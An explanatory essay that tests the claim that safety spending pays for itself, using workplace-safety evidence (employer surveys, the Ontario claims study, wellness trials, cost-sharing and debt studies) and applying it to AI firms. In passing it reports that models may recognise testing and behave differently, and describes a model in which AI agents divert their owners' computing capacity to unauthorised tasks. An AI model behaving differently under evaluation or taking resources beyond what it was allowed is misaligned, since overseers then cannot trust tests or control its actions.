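# Does AI safety spending pay for itself? Evidence from workplace safety and what it implies for AI firms

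## What a business case for safety has to show

AI safety spending is the money, staff and time that companies devote to keeping their AI systems from causing harm. It ranges from fixing errors that annoy customers to holding back a finished model because it might be dangerous. Some people expect companies to do most of this voluntarily, because they think accidents cost more than prevention. This is the business case for safety, the claim that a safety measure earns the firm more than it costs, regardless of any moral or legal duty.

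The claim that safety pays is popular around the AI industry. Transformer's *How profits can drive AI safety* compares AI safety with cybersecurity, now a $300 billion industry, and argues that good security made online business possible rather than slowing it down. Press profiles of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, make the same claim from one company's example. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* presents the company as betting that safety can be a winning strategy, and Fortune's *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* credits that bet with helping to win over big business.

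Employers have heard for generations that preventing injuries at work saves money. ISHN, a trade magazine for safety professionals, called "safety pays" an old idea, citing a 1951 Harvard Business Review article on estimating accident costs. Governments also make this argument. OSHA's *Business Case for Safety and Health*, from the US workplace safety regulator, says an effective safety programme can reduce injuries, and with them compensation payments, medical bills and lost productivity.

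The workplace is a useful precedent because its records make it possible to check whether safety spending pays for itself. Injuries are common and insurers pay for them, so each one tends to leave a claim with a recorded cost. The Institute for Work & Health's *Estimating the financial return on employers' investments* (2022) could draw on about 45,000 claims for lost working time from one Canadian province in one year, and could compare firms that had few claims with their industry average. AI failures have left no comparable records, and the worst ones that people worry about have not happened.

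### Whose money the measure saves

The private return on a safety measure is what it saves or earns for the firm that pays for it. The social return is what it saves or earns for everyone, including the firm. *Methodological Challenges in the Economic Evaluation of Occupational Health and Safety Programmes* points out that an injured worker's lost wages and the employer's lost output are largely the same loss, so an analyst adding up the social return should not count it twice.

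The two returns differ because of externalities, which are costs that one party causes and others bear. Belzer and Quinlan, in *The economics of occupational health and safety*, give an example from American trucking, where drivers spend many unpaid hours waiting to load and unload. They cite a government estimate that waiting 15 minutes beyond the customary two hours is associated with a 6.2% higher crash rate, but whoever kept the truck waiting does not pay for the crash. The firm's share of the loss from an accident is the fraction of the total cost that falls on the firm that could have prevented it.

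Private and social returns can differ even in mild cases. *Cost-Effectiveness of a Problem-Solving Intervention Aimed to Prevent Sickness Absence among Employees* (2020) compared a counselling programme for workers with stress or common mental disorders with ordinary care. The programme was worth its cost to society but not to the employer. It was associated with lower costs for long-term sick leave but higher costs for short absences, which were enough to eliminate the employer's return.

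### The arithmetic

Suppose a measure costs $1 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $50 million accident from 6% to 2%. The expected loss, meaning the chance of the accident multiplied by its cost, falls from $3 million a year to $1 million, a gross benefit of $2 million. The benefit per dollar is the gross benefit divided by the measure's cost, which is 2 in this example. A measure pays for itself when this ratio exceeds 1.

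If the firm would have borne the whole loss, its benefit per dollar is 2 and it should buy the measure. If it would have borne only a fifth, the measure saves it $0.4 million and its benefit per dollar is 0.4. Society still gets back two dollars for each dollar spent, but the firm loses 60 cents.

Now let the measure also win the firm a contract worth $0.7 million a year in profit. The firm's gain rises to $1.1 million, its benefit per dollar to 1.1, and it buys after all. In general:

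benefit per dollar = (firm's share × expected loss avoided + extra profit) ÷ cost

Without the contract, this firm would have to bear at least half the loss before the measure broke even. With the contract, 15% is enough. A fairly modest commercial gain can stand in for a large share of the loss, which is why so much of the argument about AI turns on what customers will pay for. (Society gains less from the contract than the firm does, since a rival may have lost the same business.)

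Popular versions of the business case often leave out the cost of prevention. OSHA's "$afety Pays" calculator uses a firm's profit margin, the average cost of an injury and a multiplier for indirect costs to work out the sales needed to cover that injury. At a 5% margin, an injury that costs the firm $40,000 takes $800,000 of sales to cover. That is a good way to get an executive's attention, but it cannot show that prevention pays, because the calculation includes neither the price of prevention nor the number of injuries it would avert. In *On the Economics of Industrial Safety* (1974), the economist Walter Oi complained that the case histories in favour of more safety largely neglected the cost of prevention, and that safety writers simply assumed it was lower than the benefit.

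### Average and marginal returns

In Oi's account, accidents cost a firm less as it lowers its injury rate, but each further reduction costs more to achieve than the one before. The firm does best when the next dollar of prevention saves exactly one dollar of accident costs, and it loses money by making itself safer beyond that point. Even a perfectly informed employer who bears every cost will therefore tolerate some accidents, so a business case for safety never justifies eliminating them all.

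The average return on a firm's safety budget is also a poor guide to the marginal return, the return on the next dollar. For the firm that bears its whole loss and has cut its accident risk to 2%, a second measure, also costing $1 million a year, would lower the risk to 1.4% and avoid another $0.3 million. If the firm buys both, it spends $2 million and avoids $2.3 million. Its safety manager can truthfully report a benefit of $1.15 per dollar, even though the second million returned only 30 cents per dollar.

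Returns on workplace safety spending vary by measure. Across 56 cost–benefit cases described by OSHwiki, an online encyclopedia run by the European Union's workplace safety agency, replacing or avoiding a hazard brought the highest returns, and training and protective equipment brought the lowest. Returns also vary between firms, which an average can hide. In the Ontario study, 41% of manufacturers had a benefit–cost ratio below 1, although the average for manufacturers was above 1.

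Models of AI safety spending have the same shape. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) writes a firm's unit cost as a + b/n^β, where n is the amount of data used for safety training, b is the part of the cost that such training can reduce, and β sets how fast that part falls. If β is one half, each halving of the avoidable cost takes four times as much data. Gordon and Loeb used a formula of the same form in 2002 for spending to prevent security breaches.

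Where a firm stops on this curve depends on its share of the loss. A firm that bears the whole loss stops when the next dollar of spending avoids a dollar of loss. A firm that bears a fifth of the loss, and gains no extra sales from safety, stops when the next dollar avoids five dollars of loss. It skips every measure with a social return between one and five dollars per dollar spent. Such a firm can report an excellent return on its safety budget partly because the budget is too small.

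### Four premises

For profit alone to pay for AI safety, four things have to be true:

1. Prevention works at a reasonable cost.
2. The loss would fall on the firm that could have prevented it.
3. Managers can see the return and wait for it.
4. Safety does not cost more in sales or time than it saves.

The easiest of these to take for granted is that prevention works. The worked example assumed that prevention cut the risk from 6% to 2%. A factory with injuries every year can estimate both numbers from its own history, but nobody has observed either one for a rare AI accident. Testing only partly fills this gap. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of research on general-purpose AI, warns that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may then behave differently.

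Employers bear some of the loss from accidents through wages, because workers who know that a job is dangerous ask for more money to do it. The employer therefore pays for some of the risk before anyone gets hurt. Oi includes this premium in the firm's accident costs, and notes that when workers underestimate the danger, the premium shrinks and the firm has less reason to spend on safety. People who have no dealings with an AI company cannot bargain for a higher wage or a lower price in return for the risk they bear.

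Even within the AI industry, the loss from an unsafe model can fall on a firm other than the one that trained it. Tsoy models a developer (a company that trains an AI model) selling access to several deployers, which build the model into their own products. Only the deployers bear the loss when the model fails. The developer profits from a safer model through the fees it can negotiate. Those fees do not capture the whole benefit, so the developer may invest less in safety than would be best for the industry as a whole.

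The business case for safety is weaker still when all firms share the risk. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, describes an economy in which AI agents, systems that carry out work on their own, divert some of their owners' computing capacity to tasks the owners never authorised. The more capacity they divert in total, the more likely a loss that hits every firm at once. Each firm is too small to change that likelihood, so it treats the risk as fixed. In the worked example, the firm would see a 6% chance of disaster whether or not it bought the safety measure. It would therefore ignore the benefit of lowering the shared risk, even though it would suffer part of the loss. The firm still has one private reason to restrain its agents, which is that diverted capacity earns nothing.

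Even if a safety measure pays for the firm, someone inside the firm still has to choose it. In *For whom does safety pay?*, the sociologist Andrew Hopkins looked at disasters including the Bhopal chemical leak and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire. He concluded that whether safety pays in the abstract is irrelevant unless it pays for the people who make the decisions, and that often it does not. The worked example suggests why. A manager who holds the job for four years has a 78% chance of seeing no accident without the measure and a 92% chance with it. The manager would therefore most likely see no accident either way, and the only visible difference would be the $4 million spent on the measure.

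Companies can also miss out on returns that arrive every year. Belzer and Quinlan describe how JB Hunt, a large American trucking company, began hiring experienced drivers at higher pay. Crash rates fell by more than half, and later research found that each of these drivers was worth over $10,000 a year more to the company than a lower-paid novice. Belzer and Quinlan's best guess is that companies that keep hiring novices are being irrational, because their managers assume that any extra pay must come out of profit. That may be right, but experienced drivers are also in limited supply, so the same gain might not be available to every company that wanted it.

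Safety measures can also cost a firm sales and time, which accounts of safety spending tend to miss because no one bills the firm for them. Oi counted a slower assembly line as a safety expense, valued at the goods it would otherwise have produced. Suppose the $1 million measure also delays a product and loses the firm $0.5 million in profit. Its true cost is $1.5 million, and the firm that bore a fifth of the loss and won the contract now gets $0.73 per dollar instead of $1.10. This cost is a serious concern for AI companies. In an interview reported by Fortune (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company is under great commercial pressure and that "we make it even harder" with its safety work. The profiles that credit safety with winning customers may still be right, since the measures that attract buyers need not be the ones that slow the company down.

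### The AI spending in question

"AI safety" covers activities with very different costs and beneficiaries, and a firm may have good reason to pay for one and none to pay for another. Six kinds of spending matter here:

- Reliability work makes a model's output accurate and steady enough to depend on, with fewer invented facts and botched tasks.
- Security keeps intruders from stealing the model, reading users' data or taking control of an agent.
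- Misuse safeguards make it harder for users to do harm with the model, for instance through content filters, checks on who the users are, and closing the accounts of criminals.
- Testing before release includes standard benchmarks, evaluations for dangerous abilities, and red-teaming, in which people or automated systems attack a model to find its weaknesses.
- Alignment research looks for ways to make models pursue the goals that people intend, including when no one is watching.
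- Delaying or withholding a model can mean a staged release to a few users, a postponed launch, or a decision not to train the model at all.

*Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, places such choices on a single scale, from measures that sacrifice little usefulness to giving up a model. A developer willing to sacrifice only so much usefulness would start with the measures that reduce risk most for the usefulness lost. Oi's firm chooses in the same way, but the developer may be giving up speed rather than money. One example in the essay is a measure as burdensome as slowing all the developer's work by 20%. According to the essay, this reasoning fails when a developer adopts safety measures to satisfy critics, regulators or its own staff, because it will choose the measures that satisfy them with the least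 sacrifice, and those may not be the ones that reduce the risk.

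## Measured returns on workplace safety

Most published estimates of employers' returns on workplace safety fall between about $1.20 and $2.60 per dollar spent. If accurate, they support the first premise, that prevention works at a reasonable cost. But the best-known estimates come from asking managers to guess the return, and the more careful ones depend on assumptions about unrecorded costs.

### Asking employers

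The most widely quoted estimate comes from the International Social Security Association and Germany's statutory accident insurers. *Calculating the International Return on Prevention for Companies* (Bräunig and Kohstall, 2013) reports interviews at 337 companies in 19 countries with people who knew the company's safety work, such as owners, financial controllers, safety officers and works council members. Interviewers asked them to picture the costs and benefits of safety on opposite sides of a pair of scales. Starting from a benefit-to-cost ratio of 1, the interviewer suggested higher or lower ratios in steps of 0.2. The average answer was 2.2, after the top and bottom 5% were dropped.

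The median company put the ratio below 2, as about 53% put it between 1 and 1.99 and another 8% put it below 1. The average was higher because a minority of companies gave very high answers, including the 9% that said 7 or more.

Bräunig and Kohstall also report costs of €1,200 and benefits of €2,645 per employee per year. They calculated the benefits by multiplying the costs by 2.2, so these figures are not a second measurement of the return. They divided the total among six kinds of benefit according to how many companies had ticked each one. The two largest were a better corporate image and better-motivated employees. Fewer disruptions and less waste, which an accountant would have the best chance of checking, came to €892, less than the €1,200 cost.

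The companies volunteered, and 91% of those asked rated the importance of safety to them in the top two points of a six-point scale. Bräunig and Kohstall accept that this could inflate the result, but think it more likely made the estimate conservative, because companies new to prevention would still have the easy gains to make. They may be right, but the sample would also miss companies that had spent money on safety and been disappointed, and safety officers have an obvious interest in the answer. An earlier German study in the same series, described in DGUV's *Return on Prevention*, gave a ratio of 1.6.

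Bräunig and Kohstall warn against over-interpreting their results: "After all, they are estimates." Their figure of 2.2 is sometimes repeated without this warning. OSHwiki, for example, explains it by stating that €1 spent yields €2.20.

The interviewers also asked what additional investment in prevention would do to company costs in the long term, which comes closer to measuring the marginal return. Although the group was keen on safety, only 52% expected costs to fall, while 24% expected no change and 24% expected them to rise.

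American researchers have put similar questions to finance executives, who have less reason to overstate the return on safety spending. Huang and colleagues (2011) surveyed more than 400 of them, and the median estimate was a return of $2 per dollar spent, according to the Institute for Work & Health. This is slightly better evidence but still opinion, and OSHA describes an earlier survey by Huang's team as a study of what executives perceived and believed.

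The answers also vary between surveys. In 2001 the insurer Liberty Mutual reported that 61% of executives put the saving at $3 or more per dollar spent on safety. In its 2005 survey, which OSHA cites as evidence, a similar share of chief financial officers put it at $2 or more. Few companies track the injuries they prevented, so most of these executives probably gave an impression rather than a calculation. The same caution applies to surveys that ask companies whether responsible AI has paid off.

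### Building an estimate from injury costs

A second approach starts with the cost of actual injuries. De Greef and colleagues (2011), working for the European Commission, estimated the cost of about 400 cases of work-related injury and illness, then worked with employers to estimate the benefits of 56 prevention measures. The Institute for Work & Health reports that the return was 1.29 under conservative assumptions and 2.18 under looser ones. Both figures cover the same measures, so the difference between a modest return and a very good one came entirely from the assumptions.

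Two other estimates are similar in size. Ikpe and colleagues (2012) used figures from about 80 British construction contractors and found that the benefits of safety spending, including intangible ones, were about 2.6 times its cost. Ohio's workers' compensation agency gives employers matching grants for safer equipment. Miller and colleagues (2017) estimated that $14.3 million of these grants in 2015 produced between $22 million and $39 million in avoided compensation costs and productivity gains. If the $14.3 million excludes the employers' own contributions, the return on total spending would be lower.

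The Ontario study by the Institute for Work & Health describes its method in enough detail to show where the return comes from. Amounts are in Canadian dollars.

1. The researchers estimated what a claim for lost working time costs the province's public insurer. The roughly 45,000 claims of 2018 came to $1.35 billion, plus $400 million in administration. They put the average at $39,000 in manufacturing and transportation and $78,000 in construction.
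2. They assumed that indirect costs, such as damaged equipment, replacement staff and interrupted work, were twice as large again.
3. They picked out employers with at least 100 full-time staff and a claim rate 60% below the average for their line of business over six years. After exclusions, 433 remained.
4. For each employer, they worked out how many claims it would have had at the average rate, subtracted the claims it did have, and multiplied the difference by the cost per claim.
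5. They doubled the result to allow for intangible benefits such as morale, staff retention and reputation. The employers they consulted could not value these precisely, but generally agreed that they were worth at least as much as the tangible savings.
6. They divided the total by average safety spending in the employer's sector, taken from an earlier survey of 334 organisations.

Each dollar of avoided claim costs therefore becomes six dollars of benefit, because two dollars of indirect savings are added and the total is doubled. The last two columns of the table below apply this arithmetic to the published ratios to show what the returns would be without the assumptions.

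| Sector | Employers | Yearly spending per worker | Published benefit per dollar | Without intangible benefits | Claim costs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 289 | $1,515 | 1.24 | 0.62 | 0.21 |
| Transportation | 56 | $1,326 | 2.14 | 1.07 | 0.36 |
| Construction | 88 | $3,625 | 1.34 | 0.67 | 0.22 |

Only transportation breaks even without the intangible benefits, and no sector comes close when only claim costs are counted. Indirect costs are real, so the last column is too pessimistic, but the return depends heavily on their size, which nobody knows well. OSHA's *Injury and Illness Prevention Programs* puts them at between 1.1 times the direct costs, for the most severe injuries, and 4.5 times, for the least severe. That range comes from a single 1981 Stanford study of construction. If indirect costs in Ontario were 1.1 times the direct costs, the return in manufacturing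 would be 0.87, even with the intangible benefits included. At four times, the top of the range the Ontario researchers considered, it would be 2.07.

The researchers chose firms for their low claim rates, so these firms were bound to show avoided claims, whatever the cause. Some may have had newer machines or less dangerous work than others in their category. The researchers also did not know what each firm spent on safety. If the safest firms were safe because they spent more than their sector's average, the published ratios are too high.

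The study also has a bias in the other direction. It understates the return on safety spending because it compares safe firms with average ones, whose own spending also prevents injuries. As the Institute for Work & Health points out, if every firm in a sector were as safe as the best, the study's method would show no gain at all. It is hard to say which bias is larger.

The Ontario figures also include reductions in the insurer's payments as part of the employer's savings. An employer saves that money only if its premiums fall along with its claims.

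### The origin of "$4 to $6"

American safety professionals often quote a much higher return, $4 to $6 for every dollar invested, and usually credit it to OSHA. The figure was in use by July 1999, when OSHA's head, Charles Jeffress, told the National Association of Manufacturers that "studies have shown" such a return (Jeffress, 1999, *Regulations -- A WIN-WIN Proposition*). That October, he credited "several studies" in a speech to the food industry (Jeffress, 1999, *Every American employer to establish a safety and health program*). He didn't name the studies in either speech.

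The American Society of Safety Engineers' *White Paper Addressing the Return on Investment* (2002) attributed the figure to a more official-sounding source, OSHA's Office of Regulatory Analysis, which it quoted as saying that "our evidence suggests" a return of $4 to $6 and a fall in injuries of 20% or more. The white paper did not say what the evidence was. Ten years later, the MBDA, a US government agency for minority-owned businesses, repeated the figure without a source in *Employees* (2012).

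The figure is still in use. The National Safety Council (2025) gave it to Congress, citing a newer version of the society's white paper in a footnote. A few months later, the Intersociety Forum's *ISF Core Principles Report* (2025) credited it to the society without mentioning OSHA. OSHA's web page on the business case for safety does not give the figure, but it lists the society's 2002 white paper, which had cited OSHA, as evidence that safety investment pays.

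None of these documents identifies an underlying study. The figure may plausibly come from the economic analysis for a rule OSHA was drafting at the time, which would have required employers to set up safety programmes. Jeffress was promoting that rule in both speeches. If so, the cost estimate behind the figure was disputed. According to EHS Today's *Health and Safety Program Rule Expensive*, a review panel reported that the rule could cost small businesses 10 to 20 times what OSHA had estimated. The panel included small-business representatives, who had their own reasons to expect high costs. If costs were ten times higher, a return of $4 to $6 per dollar spent would fall to 40 to 60 cents.

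When OSHA made the case for a similar rule in 2012, it estimated that safety programmes would reduce injuries by 15% to 35% at employers that did not yet have one. This would save $9 billion to $23 billion a year in compensation costs, before subtracting the cost of the programmes.

### Success stories and missing comparisons

Safety organisations also rely on individual successes. One of OSHA's examples is Anthony Forest Products, an Arkansas wood products company that invested about $50,000 in safety improvements and training and saved over $1 million in five years, a return of more than $20 per dollar. The figure may well be accurate, but the company belonged to a scheme that recognises small employers with exemplary safety programmes. A firm that spent $50,000 and saved nothing would be unlikely to qualify for the scheme or appear on OSHA's website.

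Before-and-after comparisons can mislead even when the companies weren't chosen for their success. In his October 1999 speech, Jeffress praised a food distributor in Houston that had 201 injuries in 1996, the year OSHA inspected and fined it. A year later its injuries and illnesses had fallen by 25%. The company had made sensible changes, such as rearranging its warehouse and putting brakes on its handtrucks. But companies tend to act on safety after a bad year, and a bad year is often followed by a better one anyway. Injuries had also been falling nationwide for five years, as Jeffress noted.

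Safe and dangerous firms are hard to compare because they may also differ in other ways. OSHA cites a study of new small businesses in British Columbia in which those that failed within two years had an average injury rate of 9.71, while those that lasted more than five years had a first-year rate of 3.89. Injuries may have contributed to some of the failures, but it seems at least as likely that a lack of money and experience made businesses both more dangerous to work in and more likely to fail.

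To avoid relying on opinion, researchers at the Construction Safety Research Alliance combined safety and financial data covering 4.7 billion hours of work over 11 years, as described in ENR's *Safety Is Good Business, But How Do You Prove It?*. Three quarters after a worker's death, a contractor's revenue relative to its assets was 2% lower, or about $20 million less revenue for the median contractor. The researchers found no reliable link between deaths and a company's total market value.

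This is stronger evidence than a survey, but it measures the cost of accidents rather than the return on preventing them. Lost revenue is also not the same as lost profit. Among the 34 client organisations that supplied data, there were too few deaths to measure any financial effect. The alliance's director, Matthew Hallowell, told its annual conference that there is not yet a single reliable method for measuring how safety affects profits.

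### Wellness programmes as a test of the method

Workplace wellness programmes provide a test of how far wrong such evidence can be, because researchers first estimated the programmes' returns from ordinary company data and then ran randomised trials. These programmes offer employees health screening, coaching and classes, partly in the hope of reducing medical bills, which many American employers pay.

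*Workplace Wellness Programs Can Generate Savings* (Baicker, Cutler and Song, 2010) combined the results of earlier studies and estimated that each dollar spent on a wellness programme reduced medical costs by about $3.27 and absence costs by about $2.73. It included only studies with a comparison group, so its evidence is better than most of the evidence on workplace safety. In many of those studies, however, employees chose whether to take part.

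In *What Do Workplace Wellness Programs Do?*, Jones, Molitor and Reif (2019) randomly assigned nearly 5,000 University of Illinois employees either to a group that could join a wellness programme they had set up or to a control group that could not. After more than two years, they found no significant effect on medical spending or productivity. Their results were precise enough to rule out 84% of earlier estimates of the effects on medical spending and absence.

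Jones, Molitor and Reif could also see why the earlier estimates had been so high. Employees who chose to take part already had lower medical bills the year before the programme began. When the researchers ignored the random assignment and compared participants with non-participants, they found apparent savings much like those in earlier studies.

The second trial took place at BJ's Wholesale Club, an American retail chain with about 33,000 employees at the 160 worksites studied. Song and Baicker (2019), in *Effect of a Workplace Wellness Program on Employee Health and Economic Outcomes*, randomly chose 20 of these sites to receive a wellness programme. After 18 months, more employees at those sites than at the others said they exercised regularly and managed their weight. There was no significant difference in medical spending, absence, job performance or clinical measures such as blood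 pressure. Both researchers had worked on the 2010 review, but their trial did not confirm the savings estimated there.

These trials are a good reason to distrust estimates of the return on safety that compare firms that chose to invest with firms that did not. Well-run companies may spend more on safety and also have fewer injuries for other reasons, just as healthier employees were more likely to sign up for wellness classes. The interview studies are weaker still because they have no comparison group.

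Preventing injuries could still pay despite the results of the wellness trials. A wellness programme works only if people change their habits, and the diseases it aims to prevent can take decades to develop, whereas a guard on a saw protects anyone who uses it from the day it is fitted. A study of randomly assigned inspections in California, cited by OSHA, found fewer injury claims and lower compensation costs at the inspected workplaces.

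### Where the evidence is strongest

The best support for the first premise comes from studies of particular safety measures. *A Systematic Review of Workplace Ergonomic Interventions with Economic Analyses* (2010), led by Emile Tompa, who also worked on the Ontario study, covers 35 studies of ergonomic programmes across nine sectors. These programmes redesign tasks, tools and workstations to put less strain on the body. The studies differed too much for their results to be averaged, so Tompa and colleagues graded the evidence in each sector.

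Evidence that ergonomic programmes were worth the money to the firm was strong in manufacturing and warehousing, moderate in health care and administrative support, limited in transportation and insufficient in the other sectors. But more than half of the studies had poor economic analyses.

Ergonomics probably does well in factories and warehouses because strain injuries are common there, so a firm can soon see whether they have declined, and because a workstation that is easier on the back may also be faster to use. The return still depends on doing the work properly. OSHA's 2012 paper cites research on a Pennsylvania scheme that gave employers cheaper insurance for setting up safety committees. Injuries fell most at the firms that complied most fully, which OSHA took as further evidence that programmes existing only on paper do not work.

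Reliability work is the closest AI equivalent to workplace safety, because a model's everyday errors are frequent enough to count. An AI company can also give a safeguard to a random half of its users and compare complaints, cancellations and costs between the two groups, an experiment few factories can run. This method would not work for an accident that may happen once in twenty years.

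## Why employers still spend too little on prevention

Some prevention clearly pays for itself, yet governments and safety organisations still have to persuade employers to invest in it. The economist Peter Dorman posed this puzzle in the title of a 2000 book chapter, *If Safety Pays, Why Don't Employers Invest in It?* One explanation is that managers overlook real savings. Another is that much of the saving goes to other people or arrives too late to matter to whoever controls the budget. Both are partly true, but the evidence for the second is better.

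### Who pays for an injury

American employers pay for injuries mainly by buying workers' compensation insurance. The Congressional Research Service's *Workers' Compensation* (2016) describes the system as a grand bargain dating from the early twentieth century. Injured workers give up the right to sue their employer in return for benefits regardless of fault. This limits what an injury can cost the firm.

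*Workers' Compensation Benefits and Shifting Costs for Occupational Injury and Illness* (Leigh and Marcin, 2012) estimates that workers' compensation paid $51.7 billion in benefits in 2007, about 21% of the roughly $250 billion that work-related injuries and illnesses cost the United States that year. Workers and their families bore about half of the total cost, and private health insurance and government programmes paid most of the remainder.

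Workers' compensation covered a much larger share of medical costs than of lost productivity. According to the trade news service WorkCompCentral, it paid $30 billion of the $67 billion in medical costs, or 45%. Employers' group health plans paid another $14 billion, workers paid $10 billion, and the public programmes Medicare and Medicaid together paid $12.5 billion. Workers' compensation paid only $22 billion of the $183 billion in lost productivity, or 12%.

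This 21% is only a rough guide to the employer's share of the loss. Employers also help pay for health insurance, and they lose output when an accident stops production. But insurance spreads the cost of one firm's injuries over many firms, so a firm that improves its own record may save well under a fifth of the loss.

British figures are similar. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, estimates that injuries and ill health from current working conditions cost £24.6 billion in 2024/25. Individuals bore £14.5 billion of this (59%), the government £5.4 billion (22%) and employers £4.6 billion (19%). Workers may bear an even larger share in Australia. *Characterising the Burden of Work-Related Injuries in South Australia* cites an official estimate that they bore 74% of the cost in 2012–13.

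The British split depends heavily on the value HSE puts on pain, disability and early death, which it calls human costs. In HSE's *Costs to Britain of workplace fatalities and self-reported injuries and ill health* (2025), which covers the previous year, human costs are £12.7 billion of the £22.9 billion total. Without them, the employers' share would be about 42% instead of 19%. But people would pay a lot to avoid pain and early death, so leaving out human costs would badly understate what prevention is worth to society.

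The same report shows why employers may have the least reason to prevent the worst injuries. About 16,000 British workers a year leave work for good because of an injury or illness from their job, and they account for over 80% of the government's costs from work-related injury and illness. The employer pays for some sick leave and disruption and then hires a replacement, while the worker and the taxpayer keep paying for decades.

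If the returns of $1.20 to $2.60 that researchers have reported for employers are roughly right, a share of about a fifth means that society's return on the same measures is probably higher. It also means there are likely to be many other measures that would benefit society but that no employer has bought.

### Higher pay for dangerous work

Economists have long objected that figures like these understate employers' share of the loss, because workers demand extra pay for dangerous jobs. Adam Smith argued in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that unpleasant jobs have to pay more to attract workers. Modern economists, most prominently W. Kip Viscusi, have tried to measure the extra pay for danger by comparing workers with similar education and experience who face different risks.

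Suppose 100 workers each earn an extra $500 a year because their job causes one more injury among them annually than a comparable job would. Their employer then pays $50,000 in extra wages for each additional injury, whether or not anyone files a claim. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) cites a review by Viscusi and Joseph Aldy in which the average premium was $20,000 to $70,000 per expected injury. Most of the underlying research covers the 1970s and 1980s, and Cohn and Wardlaw convert the range to $50,000–$300,000 in 2005 dollars.

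They also examined whether injuries lower companies' market value. A one-standard-deviation increase in a company's injury rate was associated with a 6.1% lower market value the next year, which they estimate as a cost of about $99,000 per injury. If firms lose that much, they bear far more than a fifth of the loss from injuries.

The estimate is probably too high, though. Cohn and Wardlaw's introduction cites 3.5 million work injuries and illnesses a year at a total cost of $250 billion, or about $71,000 per case. Taken literally, their result would mean that firms bear more than the entire cost of an injury. They advise taking it "with a grain of salt" and point out that badly managed companies are likely to have both more injuries and lower valuations.

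Even where the premium exists, it encourages safety only if it falls when the job becomes safer, and for that to happen workers have to notice the improvement. A roofer can see whether there is a guard rail, but a refinery worker may not know that the company has postponed maintenance on a valve. If workers can't tell a careful employer from a careless one, both will have to pay about the same wage, and the careful one's spending on safety won't reduce its wage bill.

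Workers also need enough bargaining power to turn down a dangerous job or demand more money for it. In *Wage Compensation for Dangerous Work Revisited* (1998), Dorman and Paul Hagstrom adjusted for differences between industries and found good evidence of a wage premium for danger only among union members. Many non-union workers in dangerous jobs earned less than similar workers in safer ones. The dispute isn't settled, because Viscusi and others have continued to find premiums using better data on deaths, but workers with few alternatives probably can't get full compensation for the risks they take.

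The wage argument is weakest for diseases that take decades to appear. Asbestos can cause mesothelioma, a cancer that usually develops decades after exposure. A shipyard worker in the 1960s could not have bargained for higher pay to cover a danger that nobody had explained to him. HSE counts 2,146 mesothelioma deaths from past asbestos exposure in Britain in 2024, compared with 126 workers killed in accidents in 2025/26.

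Insurance has done little to fill the gap. Leigh and John Robbins estimated that American workers' compensation programmes failed to compensate 98.9% of deaths from occupational disease in 1999. HSE leaves these slow-developing diseases out of its annual cost estimate, so employers' true share of the loss in Britain may be below 19%.

Even an employer that expected to pay in the end would have little financial reason to worry. At a discount rate of 8%, a $1 million claim due in 30 years is equivalent to about $100,000 today. The managers who saved money on dust control will probably have retired by then, and the company may no longer exist.

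### Budgets and earnings targets

Some of the savings from safety go to the employer, but it has to wait for them. Suppose a $1 million measure would save a firm $300,000 a year for five years. If the firm can borrow at 8%, those savings are worth about $1.2 million today, so it should go ahead. If it is in trouble and has to pay 20%, they are worth only about $0.9 million, which is less than the measure costs. A firm that can't borrow at all may have to turn down the measure however good the return.

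Cohn and Wardlaw tested whether a shortage of money leads to more injuries. They matched US government records of workplace injuries between 2002 and 2009 with the accounts of the 2,251 companies that owned the workplaces. When a company's debt rose by one standard deviation, about 22% of its assets, the injury rate at its workplaces was 5.6% higher the following year. The rate of injuries serious enough to keep someone off work rose by 6.5%.

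These results come from comparing each workplace with itself in other years, so they don't simply reflect indebted companies doing more dangerous work. Injuries also followed debt rather than preceding it, so accidents are less likely to have caused the debt. The evidence on cash was weaker. Companies with more cash had fewer injuries, but the link disappeared when Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace only with itself.

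They therefore looked at three events that changed some companies' finances for reasons unrelated to safety, and compared the affected companies' workplaces with similar ones whose owners were unaffected. To put the results on one scale, they calculated the effect of a change in yearly cash flow equal to about 15% of a company's assets, a larger change than these events typically caused.

- In 2004, Congress let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%. For companies with such profits, the extra cash went with an 8.7% fall in injury rates.
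- When credit dried up in 2007 and 2008, companies with large debts about to fall due had trouble replacing them. The loss of cash went with an 11.9% rise in injury rates.
- Rising oil prices gave oil producers more money to spend on their other businesses. At those other businesses, the extra cash went with an 8.4% fall in injury rates.

Each test has weaknesses. In the financial crisis test, the affected workplaces already differed from the others in several ways, and the oil test covered only 150 affected workplaces at 19 companies. But it would be quite a coincidence if tests based on three unrelated events were all wrong in the same direction. In the two tests where Cohn and Wardlaw checked, the effects were also larger at more indebted companies, as one would expect if lack of money was the cause.

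When a company breaks the terms of a loan, its lender typically gains more say over how it operates. According to *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023), the resulting pressure to cut costs makes work more dangerous for ordinary employees.

More money does not always make work safer, because a boom also raises the value of every hour spent on production. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2025) studied American metal mines and found that injuries and breaches of safety rules rose when metal prices did. Injuries fell only when mines received extra cash without an increase in the value of what they produced. Leading AI companies have raised enormous sums but also face strong demand, so the effect of high prices is probably more relevant to them than the effect of extra cash.

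Pressure can also come from the stock market. A company whose earnings fall short of analysts' forecasts can expect its share price to drop. *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) compared injury rates at companies that had met or only just beaten the forecast with rates at companies that had missed it or beaten it comfortably. Many companies in the first group had presumably strained to meet the forecast.

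*Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017), an article for general readers, covers 868 American companies from 2002 to 2011. It reports injury rates 5% to 15% higher in periods when a company met or just beat the earnings forecast. About one worker in 24 was injured at those companies, compared with one in 27 at the others. Companies that missed their forecasts did not have high injury rates, which suggests that the injuries were not just a symptom of a struggling business.

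Caskey and Ozel found two likely causes. Employees were working harder, which can mean longer hours or skipped procedures, and companies were cutting the kind of spending that includes training and maintenance. The researchers could not observe safety budgets directly, so they partly inferred the second cause.

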